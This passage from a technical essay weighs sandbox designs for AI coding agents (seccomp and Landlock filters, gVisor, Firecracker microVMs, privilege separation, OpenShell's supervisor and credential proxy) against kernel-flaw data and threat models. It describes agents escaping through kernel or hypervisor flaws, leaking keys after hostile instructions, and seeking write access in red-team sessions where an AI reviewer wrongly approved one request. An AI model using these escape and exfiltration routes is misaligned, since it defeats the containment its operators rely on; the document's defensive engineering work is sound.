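Uncertainty about the overall rate can greatly change the chance of no flaw. Suppose a million-line kernel is equally likely to have λ = 1 or λ = 19. The average is still 10, but the chance of no flaw is now about 18 per cent, because it is 37 per cent in the first case and practically zero in the second. The figure of 0.005 per cent is therefore not a reliable probability for a real kernel. The ranking is more dependable, since at any given rate fewer reachable lines mean a higher chance of no flaw.

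### Would a smaller kernel have stopped real flaws?

Biggs, Lee and Heiser tested the case for small kernels empirically. They examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 (at least 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale). For each one, they asked what would have happened in a hypothetical operating system that does everything Linux does but is built on seL4. Such a system would run drivers, file systems and network software as separate programs with few privileges.

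The potential victim was an imaginary bug-free application that needs a network connection, stored files and a screen. Two of the authors classified each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information about three. The other 112 fell into five groups:

| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application unaffected | 33 | 29% |
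| Application unaffected if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service the application uses | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter data through such a service | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as before | 5 | 4% |

The second group consists of flaws in jobs that any kernel has to do itself, such as managing page tables. Verification would have removed these flaws because seL4 has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The last group includes a touchscreen-driver flaw that let an attacker replace the phone's firmware, which sits below any kernel.

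Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 per cent of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical, but that figure is too high for judging a sandbox. If the policy forbids an agent to read other users' files and the agent takes over the file service, the policy has failed, even if the attack goes no further. For a policy about secrecy and integrity, the 57 per cent in the first three groups is a better figure. Some of the 43 weakly mitigated cases would also be harmless to a particular sandbox, depending on which services hold the data it protects.

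Heiser and his colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but the bigger doubts are about the study's design. Heiser helped to create seL4, so he had a stake in the design they were judging. They assumed an application written not to trust the services it uses, for instance by encrypting its files, and acknowledged that most current applications are not written this way. Their analysis also removed Linux's old flaws without adding any new ones, though programmers would surely introduce some while rewriting so much software as separate services.

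The sample is also a poor match for AI agents. The study notes that CVSS gives higher scores to flaws that an attacker can use over a network. An agent in a sandbox, however, is already running programs on the machine. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw disclosed in 2026 that lets a local user take full control, scored only 7.8 and would not have qualified for the sample. The study is still good evidence for moving code out of the privileged kernel, but it can't show how much safety each deleted line adds, because the hypothetical system keeps all of Linux's functions.

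### The 2026 vulnerability counts

The public record of Linux flaws, which are listed as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has grown greatly since that study. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman published a chart of the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルで修正される脆弱性が急増、1リリース2000件に迫る* (2026) gives the chart's figures as about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,250 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. A Russian report on the same chart, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), gives only lower bounds of 1,000 for 7.0 and 1,500 for 7.2. When asked, Kroah-Hartman said the chart counts flaws fixed in each release rather than new ones, so the rise doesn't show that new versions of Linux are less secure than old ones.

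Totals for the year are harder to reconcile. Cybernews repeats a figure from Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-based security tools, of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since January. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* reports Kroah-Hartman's count for January to June as 2,308. Both can only be right if more than 3,600 appeared after June. Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, counted 481 published between 1 and 23 July. At that pace, another 3,600 would have taken until late December, so publication must have sped up sharply if Depthfirst is correct. That is possible, but 2,308 is the safer number to cite, as a count for half a year.

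Either total depends heavily on the kernel project's reporting rules. Its team assigns a CVE to any bug fix that might matter for security, a policy the Linux kernel documentation calls "overly cautious". The team does this because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when a developer fixes it. Kroah-Hartman says that companies such as Apple and Microsoft report only the flaws they rate as high severity, so vendors' CVE counts are not directly comparable.

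The timing of CVE entries can also be misleading. More than 400 of July's entries appeared on a single Sunday, when Kroah-Hartman caught up with a review queue that had grown during six weeks of conferences and holidays. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, counted 177 entries in March, 378 in April and 892 in May, with a few days of May remaining. Three earlier months had higher totals, but they included backfilled entries.

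A long list of CVEs may also contain few flaws that an attacker would want. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, had a series of Claude models sort the 481 July entries by severity and exposure, with later passes trying to refute earlier findings. None was an emergency for Linux users in general. Nine were serious for particular set-ups, and four of those were in the top group. Two of the four were in KVM's support for AMD's encrypted virtual machines. One of these let a guest take control of the host, so it matters more than hundreds of the other entries to an operator who runs untrusted agents in such machines.

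The sorting was not fully reliable, as Alsawaf acknowledged. It excluded one KVM flaw, CVE-2026-53359, because developers had already fixed it. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists the same flaw, under the name Januscape, as a hypervisor escape. Operators who haven't installed the fix are still exposed to it.

### What faster flaw finding does to a large TCB

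The argument that AI makes every excess line more dangerous fits the same model. Let q be the chance that an attacker finds any given flaw and learns to use it in the time available. The expected number of usable flaws is then qλ, and the chance of having none is exp(−qλ).

The million-line system from the table has λ = 10, and the 10,000-line system has λ = 0.1. If q is 1 per cent, the large system has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and the small one 99.9 per cent. Many organisations would accept that difference to keep a convenient kernel. If AI raises q to 10 per cent, the large system's chance falls to 37 per cent, while the small one still has 99 per cent. The large system was safe mostly because its flaws were hard to find. Unmitigated Risk makes a similar point about schedules, arguing that a team with six months to clean up slack can't tolerate as much of it as a team with five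 years.

There is decent evidence that q is rising, though none of it measures q for an agent inside a sandbox. Kroah-Hartman's slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* give the mean time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that attacks now tend to start before the fix is out. A comment from the kernel security team, reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, says the team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and between five and ten a day in 2026, most of them correct. Alsawaf paid about $192 to sort his 481 vulnerabilities, or 40 cents each, and an attacker looking for targets among unpatched machines could do much the same.

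Defenders have the same tools, and every flaw they fix lowers λ. Mynavi News notes that the large number of reports also encouraged kernel developers to remove old code that nobody needed. This work may make Linux safer in the long run, but Kroah-Hartman expects the clean-up to take at least 18 months, and a fix only helps machines that receive it. Defenders can also hope to find nearly every flaw in 10,000 lines that rarely change, but not in 40 million lines with new code in every release.

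### When line counts mislead

Critics of line counting are right that a short privileged routine can matter more than a huge driver that the agent can't reach. Deleting 100,000 lines of unreachable driver code lowers the total but may do nothing for containment. A mistake in a few hundred lines that maintain second-stage page tables could expose the whole host. KVM is a small part of Linux, yet it accounted for half of the top group in Alsawaf's triage.

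Before comparing line counts, a builder should ask what an attacker would gain by taking over each component, and then whether the agent's inputs can reach it. Sizes are worth comparing only among components that are similar in both respects. Even then, a difference between 40,000 and 50,000 lines means little. The gap between Linux and seL4 is large enough to matter, since even a tenth of Linux's lines would outnumber seL4's by more than 400 to one. The gap would narrow somewhat if the comparison included the other services that a system built on seL4 needs, though only those the policy depends on should count.

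Unreachable code also creates work, because it may not stay unreachable. SMC-D was harmless to most Linux users until an update made it reachable, and they could not have predicted this from its size or history. Anyone relying on a driver being unreachable must check every path that might lead to it, and check again whenever the kernel changes, while removing the driver avoids that work.

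## Choosing between filters, user-space kernels and virtual machines

A builder can put kernel code out of an agent's reach by removing it, or by leaving the kernel unchanged and placing a layer in front of it that handles or refuses most of the agent's requests. Three common ways to add such a layer are to filter the requests that ordinary processes make to the host kernel, to answer them in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, or to give the agent a virtual machine with its own kernel.

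Tracing the same two requests through each design shows the differences. The coding agent in the earlier example shares a project folder with a developer and may contact one package proxy. Suppose it reads a source file in that folder and then sends a packet to the proxy.

### Process restrictions in a shared kernel

In a Linux container, namespaces give processes a separate view of the machine, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time those processes can use. Seccomp checks each system call against a filter before the kernel carries it out, and Landlock lets a program without administrator rights give up access to everything except chosen directories and network ports.

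How much these features protect the kernel depends on how strictly they are configured. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that Docker, a widely used container tool, blocked only 44 of about 350 system calls by default.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a stricter sandbox for agents that uses seccomp and Landlock and needs no container image or administrator rights. The kernel alone enforces rules that can be settled before a program starts, such as which folders it may read. When a decision depends on the details of a system call, seccomp pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox.

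For the file read, Landlock checks whether the file is in a permitted folder. The host kernel then fetches the contents through its usual file system and disk driver. Sandlock can hold back an agent's changes until someone accepts them, and in that mode the supervisor first chooses between the original file and the changed copy.

Sending the packet requires the supervisor, because the policy names a particular machine and Landlock can restrict only port numbers. The destination address is in the program's memory, where another part of the program could change it between the check and the connection. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. If the policy also limits which web pages the agent can request, a local proxy reads the request's headers. With encrypted traffic, this works only if the agent's programs accept a certificate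 that the sandbox supplies. The host kernel's network code then builds and sends the packet.

With Sandlock, the whole host kernel stays trusted, along with the supervisor. Sandlock's own code is about 7,000 lines, so it adds little to the trusted computing base, but it does not protect against flaws in the system calls it allows. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. They also trust the agent program that starts Sandlock and sets its policy, and confine only the commands that program runs. A builder who distrusts the agent program has to run it inside the sandbox too and have something else set the policy.

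### A user-space kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is a Go program that runs without kernel privileges. It intercepts the agent's system calls and does most of the work itself. Around the start of 2020, it supported 237 system calls using only 53 host system calls, and a seccomp filter blocked it from making any others.

When the agent opens its source file, the Sentry receives the request. In the version that Anjali and colleagues studied, the Sentry could not open host files, so it passed the request to a separate process called the Gofer. The Gofer opened the file through the host kernel, which still needed its file system and disk driver to read it.

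Netstack, the Sentry's own network software, tracks the connection and assembles the packet. The host kernel receives the packet through a virtual network interface, checks parts of it again and routes it to the proxy.

An agent that takes over the Sentry still needs another flaw, either in the Gofer or in the host code behind the permitted calls, to read the developer's other files. Keeping those files secret therefore depends on trusting the Gofer and the host kernel, but not the Sentry, provided that the Gofer can access only the project folder. The firewall rule that limits traffic to the package proxy should be outside the Sentry, because an agent that controls netstack can send any packet.

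Settings can change this list. One option in the 2020 version moved network processing back to the host kernel for speed, which raised the permitted host calls to 68. Anjali and colleagues ran gVisor in a mode that used KVM to intercept system calls. Northflank, a cloud hosting company, reports that the default mode is now Systrap, which needs no virtualisation hardware. A builder who keeps that default doesn't have to trust KVM to intercept system calls.

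### A microVM

Amazon developed Firecracker to run many customers' programs on the same machines. According to the paper *Firecracker*, the traditional choice was between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. Public cloud providers needed strong security with little overhead, so Firecracker keeps the virtual machine but removes most of its simulated hardware.

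In this design the guest kernel handles the agent's request to open the file. Its file system works out which disk blocks hold the contents and requests them from a simulated disk. Firecracker's monitor, an ordinary process on the host, receives the request and reads the blocks from one large host file that serves as the disk. The host kernel never handles the folder names or permissions inside that disk. KVM runs the guest on the real processor and controls the second-stage page table that limits the guest's memory.

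Firecracker provides no access to the host's file system (USENIX, 2020), which complicates the example because the developer and the agent are supposed to share a folder. Someone has to copy the project into the virtual machine's disk and the results back out, or add a file-sharing service, and whatever does this becomes part of the trusted computing base. Sharing too broadly can undo much of the benefit of isolation, as it did when Cowork shared the whole Mac file system.

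The guest kernel also builds the entire packet. The monitor passes it to a TAP device, a virtual network port in the host kernel, which forwards it towards the proxy. The host no longer manages the agent's connection, but it still parses packets whose contents the guest controls.

An agent that escapes from the guest into the monitor is still restricted. A companion program, the jailer, sets up namespaces and control groups, gives up administrator rights and starts the monitor. A seccomp filter then limits the monitor to 36 host calls and can also restrict their arguments. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer "a second line of defense". The bulletin also reports a flaw in the jailer that could overwrite files on the host, so the jailer is itself a trusted component.

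In October 2026, researchers disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the host kernel's network path rather than in Firecracker or KVM. iTnews reports that it let a guest run code as administrator on the host. AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. Other operators with exposed KVM hosts had to install a corrected host kernel and restart, because no change inside a guest could fix the flaw.

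Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* adds that the researchers leaked host memory on production systems at Vercel, a cloud company, but took over complete hosts only in their own laboratory. The laboratory demonstration ran Firecracker as administrator without the jailer, contrary to how operators are meant to deploy it, so it can't show whether the jailer would have contained the attack. It might not have, because the host kernel enforces the jailer's limits. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports the researcher's claim that the flaw also allowed controlled changes to kernel memory.

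The isolation also depends on KVM working correctly. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* quotes a security specialist who says that most deployments do not run the code behind Januscape, the KVM flaw mentioned earlier. Running one virtual machine inside another does use that code, so an operator can avoid this exposure by not letting guests start their own virtual machines.

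Optional devices have a similar effect. Another bulletin from AWS (2026) describes a flaw in an optional method of connecting Firecracker's simulated devices, which is off by default. Users who had turned this method on could avoid the flaw by turning it off, though this might slow disk and network access.

### Isolation inside a language runtime

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that lets a program confine code without giving it a separate process or kernel. A runtime translates the instructions and confines the code to its own block of memory. The code cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the runtime's owner supplies. It could read the source file through a function that opens files only in the project folder, and use the network through a function that connects only to the proxy.

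The trusted parts are the runtime, its translator, the supplied functions and the host kernel that those functions use. A mistake in the translator can let the code reach the rest of the process's memory. This approach suits small tools whose needs the builder knows in advance, but it is awkward for a coding agent, which expects a shell, compilers and other ordinary Linux programs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveys agent sandboxes and lists a WebAssembly product, Capsule, that has no interactive shell suitable for such agents.

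### How much host code still runs

It seems natural that a design which moves work out of the host kernel should run less host code. Anjali and colleagues found that this wasn't so. They ran four small workloads for ten minutes each: calculation, network transfer, memory allocation and file writing. A coverage tool recorded which lines of the host kernel ran, and the researchers filtered out the activity of an idle machine as best they could. These are the combined results, out of 806,318 kernel lines:

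| Platform | Host-kernel lines run | Change from ordinary Linux | Host system calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux processes | 63,163 | – | About 350 |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | +23% | 36 |
| Linux containers | 90,595 | +43% | All except 44 |
| gVisor | 91,161 | +44% | 53 |

Firecracker ran more host code than ordinary processes did, largely because it needed KVM. gVisor also used KVM in this test, but less of it. gVisor and the containers used much the same host features for files and networking, including a layered file system and a virtual network bridge. Adding up the parts of the study's coverage diagrams gives about 20,400 lines of host networking code for containers, 19,000 for gVisor and 12,400 for Firecracker. Despite its newly written network stack, gVisor therefore used only about 7 per cent fewer lines of host networking code than containers did.

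gVisor often ran those lines less frequently. In the memory test, containers called one host function more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. Frequency matters for speed, but it is a poor measure of safety, because an attacker may need to reach a flaw only once.

The study shows that adding a boundary doesn't necessarily reduce the code exercised below it, but it doesn't show that gVisor is as exposed as a container. The four workloads made ordinary requests, while an attacker can make any request the sandbox allows. From a container, that includes most of the kernel's system calls. Under gVisor, the agent would usually have to take over the Sentry before it could choose freely among even 53 calls. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that stronger security claims would require measuring all the code reachable from each platform, which they did not do. The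 versions tested are also from January 2020, so the exact counts are weak evidence about current releases. A builder could repeat the measurement on a current system, adding malformed files and unusual packets, to learn whether a supposedly separate component still passes difficult inputs to the host.

### What each boundary costs

The extra time depends on whether the agent gets one sandbox for a whole task or a new one for every command. Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

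| Design | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap, two tools for restricting processes | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

The reported experiments cover only Sandlock and Docker with administrator rights, so the other figures are rough guides. By these figures, an agent that starts 40 fresh sandboxes a minute would spend a quarter of a second of each minute on start-up with Sandlock, 4 seconds with Firecracker and 8 with gVisor. Keeping one microVM for the whole task makes start-up time almost irrelevant, but a harmful command can then leave files or running programs behind for the next command.

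Filtering can add almost no overhead once a program is running. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the Redis database handled about as many requests under Sandlock as without it. Checks by the supervisor do add delay, raising the median round trip for small messages between two sandboxed programs from 20 to 55 microseconds.

Anjali and colleagues measured network round trips of 146 microseconds on ordinary Linux, 149 in containers, 319 under gVisor and 371 under Firecracker. Firecracker matched ordinary Linux for network throughput, while gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits per second on a 10-gigabit link. gVisor was also slow when programs requested memory in many small pieces. All the designs performed similarly on pure calculation.

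Most of these delays are tiny compared with the time a model takes to answer. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company and reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, at most about 1 per cent of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. File reads were roughly 20 to 40 per cent slower. Maiti considered this unimportant because the agents mostly waited for the model, but the slowdown could be noticeable when a coding agent builds a large project.

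Memory use is harder to compare. Anjali and colleagues describe both gVisor and Firecracker as having low memory overhead but give no figures. A microVM needs memory for its own kernel, and its guest and host can each cache the same file. A restricted process needs neither the extra kernel nor the second cached copy. The difference may not matter for one agent on a laptop, but it adds up when an operator wants to run hundreds on a server.

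### Isolation or policy

People who favour strong isolation argue that a shared kernel is no boundary against a capable agent. Cybernews reports that the security company Depthfirst called containers "no longer a security boundary", citing the year's kernel vulnerabilities and how slowly Linux distributors deliver fixes. Namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock rules all depend on the shared kernel, so one usable flaw in it is enough to remove them, whatever the exact number of flaws. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) add that modern operating systems have a wide system-call interface.

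Prasakis reaches a similar conclusion by treating the agent as an adversary with full control inside its sandbox. SideKernel, his sandbox for Macs, therefore runs coding agents in a microVM. A microVM gives the agent fewer ways to reach the host's kernel, which is a better argument for using one than his claim that the agent can't reach it at all. That claim goes too far, since PwnEscape reached the host's kernel through network packets.

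A shared kernel can still provide some protection, so "no boundary" is also too strong a description. A process limited to a few tightly checked system calls can reach less of the kernel than one in a container with Docker's default filter. Firecracker's second line of defence relies on such restrictions. They can stop an agent that lacks a usable kernel flaw, and they make finding one harder. But for hostile code from several customers on one machine, even Wang and Zheng say that a microVM "remains the right answer".

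The opposing argument is that most harm comes from actions the sandbox permits. An agent's task might require it to read private data, process text from strangers and contact an outside service. Hostile text can then cause the agent to send out the private data without exploiting any flaw in the operating system. Stronger isolation doesn't prevent this if the sandbox still allows the same traffic.

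Maiti's audit found 12 access keys in one agent's shell settings, including keys for a code-hosting account and a model service. Another agent's credential file was readable by every process on its machine. The agents ran on virtual machines, but the keys were inside those machines too, so the virtual machine boundary did not protect them. Maiti's remedy was to keep keys in a separate proxy that adds them to approved requests. An agent then cannot copy a key, but it can still misuse any request the proxy permits.

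Wang and Zheng suggest dividing a task among sandboxes with different permissions. One sandbox could read a private file without network access and pass only selected results to another that can use the network. This works if the builder can separate the jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that the results are safe, because a compromised program can hide private data in what it passes on or give the next sandbox misleading instructions.

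The "most harm" claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody in this dispute has counted how often damage comes through each route. The containment policy is a better basis for the choice. Prasakis separates the host boundary from the network boundary. Strong isolation protects the developer's other files and other customers' data from an agent that finds a kernel flaw. It does little for data inside the sandbox, which needs limits on network traffic and credentials. A capable agent with access to anything valuable usually needs both strong isolation and these limits.

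### Testing the layers separately and together

In July 2026, Red Hat tested this combination by running the same coding agent in three arrangements on its OpenShift platform. The first used Kata, which runs each container in a microVM. The second used an ordinary container running NVIDIA's OpenShell, which applies seccomp, Landlock and a network policy. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

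Red Hat tested each arrangement against two attacks. The first tried to send the agent's environment settings, which can include access keys, to an unauthorised machine. Red Hat ran the command directly rather than trying to persuade the model to run it, to see what would happen if the model had already followed a hostile instruction. The second attack used Copy Fail, the kernel flaw mentioned earlier.

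| Protection | Sending data out | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kata microVM alone | Data leaked | Stopped |
| OpenShell policy alone | Stopped | Reached another container |
| OpenShell inside Kata | Stopped | Stopped |

The microVM did not stop the data leak, because the command made an ordinary network connection. OpenShell blocked that connection but depended on the same kernel that Copy Fail attacked. Red Hat labels the second failure "host compromised", although its demonstration showed only that a change made in one container appeared in another. That change would still violate a policy that forbids the agent to alter other containers' files.

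This is good evidence that each layer can miss an attack the other stops, but two attacks are too few to show how often either layer would work. Red Hat sells the platform and had argued for combining the layers before it ran the test. The kernel attack failed inside Kata partly because Kata serves files to the guest differently, so the test didn't show how well the microVM would contain an agent that had taken over the guest kernel.

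Running the two attacks separately left out an important case. OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share a kernel with the programs they restrict, and in the combined arrangement this is the guest kernel. An agent that took over this kernel could disable the network policy and send data out without escaping from the microVM. A builder can avoid this by enforcing the network rule outside the guest, preferably on another machine, while leaving more detailed checks inside. An outside filter can't see everything the agent's programs do, but it can allow connections only to the package proxy.

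### Matching the boundary to the job

Process restrictions may be the best choice for a developer running many short commands because they are easy to leave on all day. This convenience improves safety if people would otherwise run agents with no sandbox. Fewer than 40 per cent of the agent users in Prasakis's survey used a sandbox, although he recruited the 80 respondents informally and warns against generalising from them. gVisor is useful where an organisation already has containers and can't easily use virtual machines. A microVM is the better default for hostile code, or for an agent that can search for kernel flaws, especially when the host holds other people's data.

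The table is for systems whose firewall is outside the agent's control. It leaves out the processor, firmware and administrators, which are part of the trusted computing base in every design.

| Boundary | Software that remains trusted | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions, such as Sandlock | Whole host kernel, supervisor, program that sets the policy | About 6 ms to start; small delay when the supervisor checks traffic | Frequent commands on a developer's machine, where kernel attacks are not the main concern |
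| WebAssembly runtime | Runtime, translator, supplied functions, host kernel | Programs must support WebAssembly | Small tools with a few known needs |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Host kernel, file proxy, outside firewall; KVM in some modes | About 200 ms to start; slower file and network access | Untrusted programs in existing container systems |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker with its jailer | KVM, host kernel, jailer, outside firewall, any service that copies or shares files | About 100 ms to start; memory for another kernel | Hostile code, or several customers on one host |
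| MicroVM with detailed network and credential rules enforced outside it | The microVM's trusted parts, plus the policy proxy and its machine | MicroVM costs, plus work to maintain the rules | Capable agents that handle private data or can use valuable accounts |

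## Dividing the remaining trusted code into parts with less privilege

Whichever boundary a builder chooses, some trusted programs must still read data the agent controls. One program unpacks the agent's results, another runs its simulated disk, and a supervisor reads its web traffic. An attacker who exploits a flaw in any of these programs gains all of that program's permissions. Privilege separation splits such a program so that the part reading untrusted input has few permissions, and the part with more permissions reads only short, simple messages.

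Suppose a service on the host receives an agent's results as a compressed archive and copies them into the project folder. The service runs under the developer's account, so it can open all the developer's files. A builder can move the unpacking code into a separate process that can read only the archive and write only to an empty folder. A much smaller process then copies the unpacked files into the project. Assume 50,000 lines of unpacking code, 500 lines in the copier, and the same illustrative rate of one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines as before. The chance that the code with access to the developer's files has no such flaw rises from about 60 per cent to 99.5 per cent.

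The kernel, which was already a trusted component, keeps the two processes apart. An agent that takes over the unpacker can still attack the kernel, so the unpacker also needs a strict system-call filter.

### Removing code or only moving it

Moving code into another process does not by itself shrink the trusted computing base. The part that moved must also pass the test of malice used to draw up the list of trusted components. Let S be the whole system, c the part in question and P the policy. Then c is outside the trusted computing base for P if

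S[c → m] satisfies P for every program m

where S[c → m] is the same system with m running in place of c, with the same permissions and connections.

A malicious unpacker can produce false results, but so can the agent. The unpacker can also produce a link that points to a private file elsewhere on the host. If the copier follows the link, it copies the private file into the project folder, so the unpacker still has to be trusted. The unpacker no longer has to be trusted for the secrecy or integrity of the developer's other files if the copier refuses links and unexpected file names.

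Builders should test all the removed parts together, because an agent that takes over one may take over the rest. Suppose one process can read private files but has no network access, and another has network access but can't read the files. The first sends the second a count of files processed. An agent that controls only one of them can't leak a file while the other works properly, but an agent that controls both can use the same connection to pass a file out.

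Some changes add to the list of trusted components. If both halves of a divided program still run under the developer's account, either half can open the developer's files, and the builder now has two programs to trust. Moving a check onto separate hardware also adds trusted components. The Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in September, includes a monitor called Sentry that runs on a separate network processor. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, agents cannot reach that processor. This protects the monitor from a flaw in the host's kernel, but a policy that depends on Sentry also depends on the extra processor's software and firmware.

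### Emulated devices

A virtual machine's simulated disk has a driver in the guest and a backend, usually on the host, that carries out the driver's requests. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two halves of a device that uses the common virtio protocol exchange data through shared memory. For each request, the driver supplies a descriptor that gives a buffer's address, its length and whether the backend may write to it. An agent that controls the guest kernel can put any values in the descriptor, and a backend that accepts a false length may read or write past the end of the buffer.

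If one host process runs all the devices, a flaw in any of them exposes everything the process can reach. A builder can give each device its own process. The disk backend then opens one disk image and has no network access, while the network backend has one virtual port and no file access. A malicious disk backend can damage only the agent's own disk, provided it serves no other guest. Firecracker's jailer applies similar limits to the whole monitor.

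Performance settings can undo this division. Linux can process virtio queues inside the kernel through a feature called vhost, which Abdollahi and colleagues offer as an option because it is faster. But vhost puts the code that reads the agent's descriptors back into the kernel, the most privileged part of the system that handles them.

### OpenShell's division of work

OpenShell, the NVIDIA software in Red Hat's test, applies privilege separation to a complete agent sandbox. Users create agents and supply policies and credentials through a gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. Inside the sandbox, a small unprivileged process called the broker starts the agent, intercepts its network calls and forwards them to the supervisor. The supervisor checks each request, opens the real connection and relays the data. Another component, the compute driver, sets up the sandbox and supervisor,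 for example in two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

Applying the test to each part gives this result:

| Part | What it could do if malicious | What it is trusted for |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Give any agent any policy or credential | Every property, in all the sandboxes it manages |
| Compute driver | Start a sandbox without its restrictions | Every property, in the sandboxes it starts |
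| Supervisor | Open forbidden connections and misuse credentials | Network rules and credentials |
| Broker | Start the agent without its file rules | File rules within the sandbox |
| Agent | Make requests that other parts check | Nothing |

Abdollahi and colleagues treat the broker as untrusted and argue that an attacker who controls it can invent requests but can reach only the addresses that the policy allows, because the supervisor makes its own check. Their version of OpenShell runs the supervisor in a separate virtual machine, but the argument also holds for two containers as long as their shared kernel keeps them isolated.

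File rules are different because the broker itself applies the Landlock restrictions. Without them, the agent could reach any file its container exposes, though not host files outside the container. Some network rules may also rely on the broker. Red Hat describes rules that depend on which program is connecting. If a supervisor outside the sandbox gets the program's name from the broker, a malicious broker can supply a false name.

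NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a version in which the supervisor runs inside each sandbox and can monitor processes, files and network requests directly. NVIDIA now describes the supervisor as running outside the agent's workload, where it can monitor less directly but is harder for the agent to attack. Running components in separate containers also slows them only slightly. On a small Arm board, Abdollahi and colleagues found that data throughput between two processes in separate containers was within 13 per cent of that between two processes without containers.

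The single channel also changes which code reads the agent's input. The agent sends a destination and a stream of bytes, and the kernel under the supervisor builds the network packets, so the host no longer processes packets that the agent composed. But the supervisor has to interpret web requests in several formats, so it handles the most complicated input of any program and also holds the credentials.

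Under privilege separation, a builder should divide the supervisor again. One process without credentials could reduce each request to a short record of its destination, operation and contents. A second could check the record, build a new request from it and add the credential. The second process shouldn't forward the agent's original bytes, because the receiving server might interpret them differently from the first process. The service at the far end of a narrow channel can still be unsafe, as OpenAI's package service demonstrated.

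### Credentials outside the sandbox

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real access key. The supervisor substitutes the real key after checking that the policy permits the request and that the agent may use that key. If hostile text causes the agent to publish its settings, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

The agent can still use the key through the supervisor, so the policy has to limit operations as well as addresses. NVIDIA says the supervisor can allow a program to read from a service while blocking writes to it.

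Keys can also leak through replies. Some services repeat parts of a request in their response, and others redirect a request to a new address, which may then receive the key. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest public-key credentials as one way to reduce this risk. The supervisor signs the request with a private key and never sends the key itself. A reply can then reveal only the signature, which is of little use for another request if it covers the operation, address and time.

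### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy failure, a program that lacks the authority to do something gets a trusted program to do it instead. This can happen even if the trusted program has no ordinary bugs and the attacker never takes it over. The failure occurs because the system checks the trusted program's permissions when it should check the requester's.

The copier that follows a link is a simple example. The agent can't read the developer's private file, but the copier can, so the kernel allows the copy. File-sharing services have the same problem. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the file service resolves every path within the folder it shares and refuses to follow links that lead outside it.

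A supervisor can become a confused deputy as well. Suppose two agents share a supervisor, and only one of them may change a code repository. If the supervisor chooses a key based only on the repository's address, the other agent can make changes too. Operators therefore need to tie each key to the sandbox that may use it. They can also issue separate keys with narrower permissions, so that a mistake by the supervisor does less harm.

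Another solution is for the requester to hand over the authority along with the request. For example, the requester can open a file under its own permissions and pass the open file to the trusted program, which then doesn't have to open the file by name using its own broader rights.

Programs that approve extra permissions need particular care. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, NVIDIA had agents try to obtain write access to a protected repository in twelve sessions totalling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and none of the agents wrote to the repository.

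One mistake in 416 is about 0.24 per cent. At that rate, a company making 10,000 such decisions a day would expect about 24 wrong approvals, although ordinary requests may be easier to judge than those in an adversarial test. The later check therefore mattered more than the reviewer's accuracy. The protection it offers depends on why it rejected the policy. If it rejected the policy for being malformed, a well-formed request for the same access might have passed.

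OpenShell also includes a prover that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. This is a good use of privilege separation, since the reviewer can read complicated explanations while a stricter program makes the final decision. But the prover only checks the permissions as its model represents them, so it can miss powers that a service grants in other ways.

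### GPUs and direct access to memory

Giving a coding agent's sandbox a GPU adds several trusted components. The agent's programs ask a driver in the kernel to reserve GPU memory and prepare queues of work. The driver interprets these requests, which can be complicated, with the kernel's full privileges. Device drivers as a whole made up about 70 per cent of Linux's code, according to a 2001 study cited in *Asterinas* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2025).

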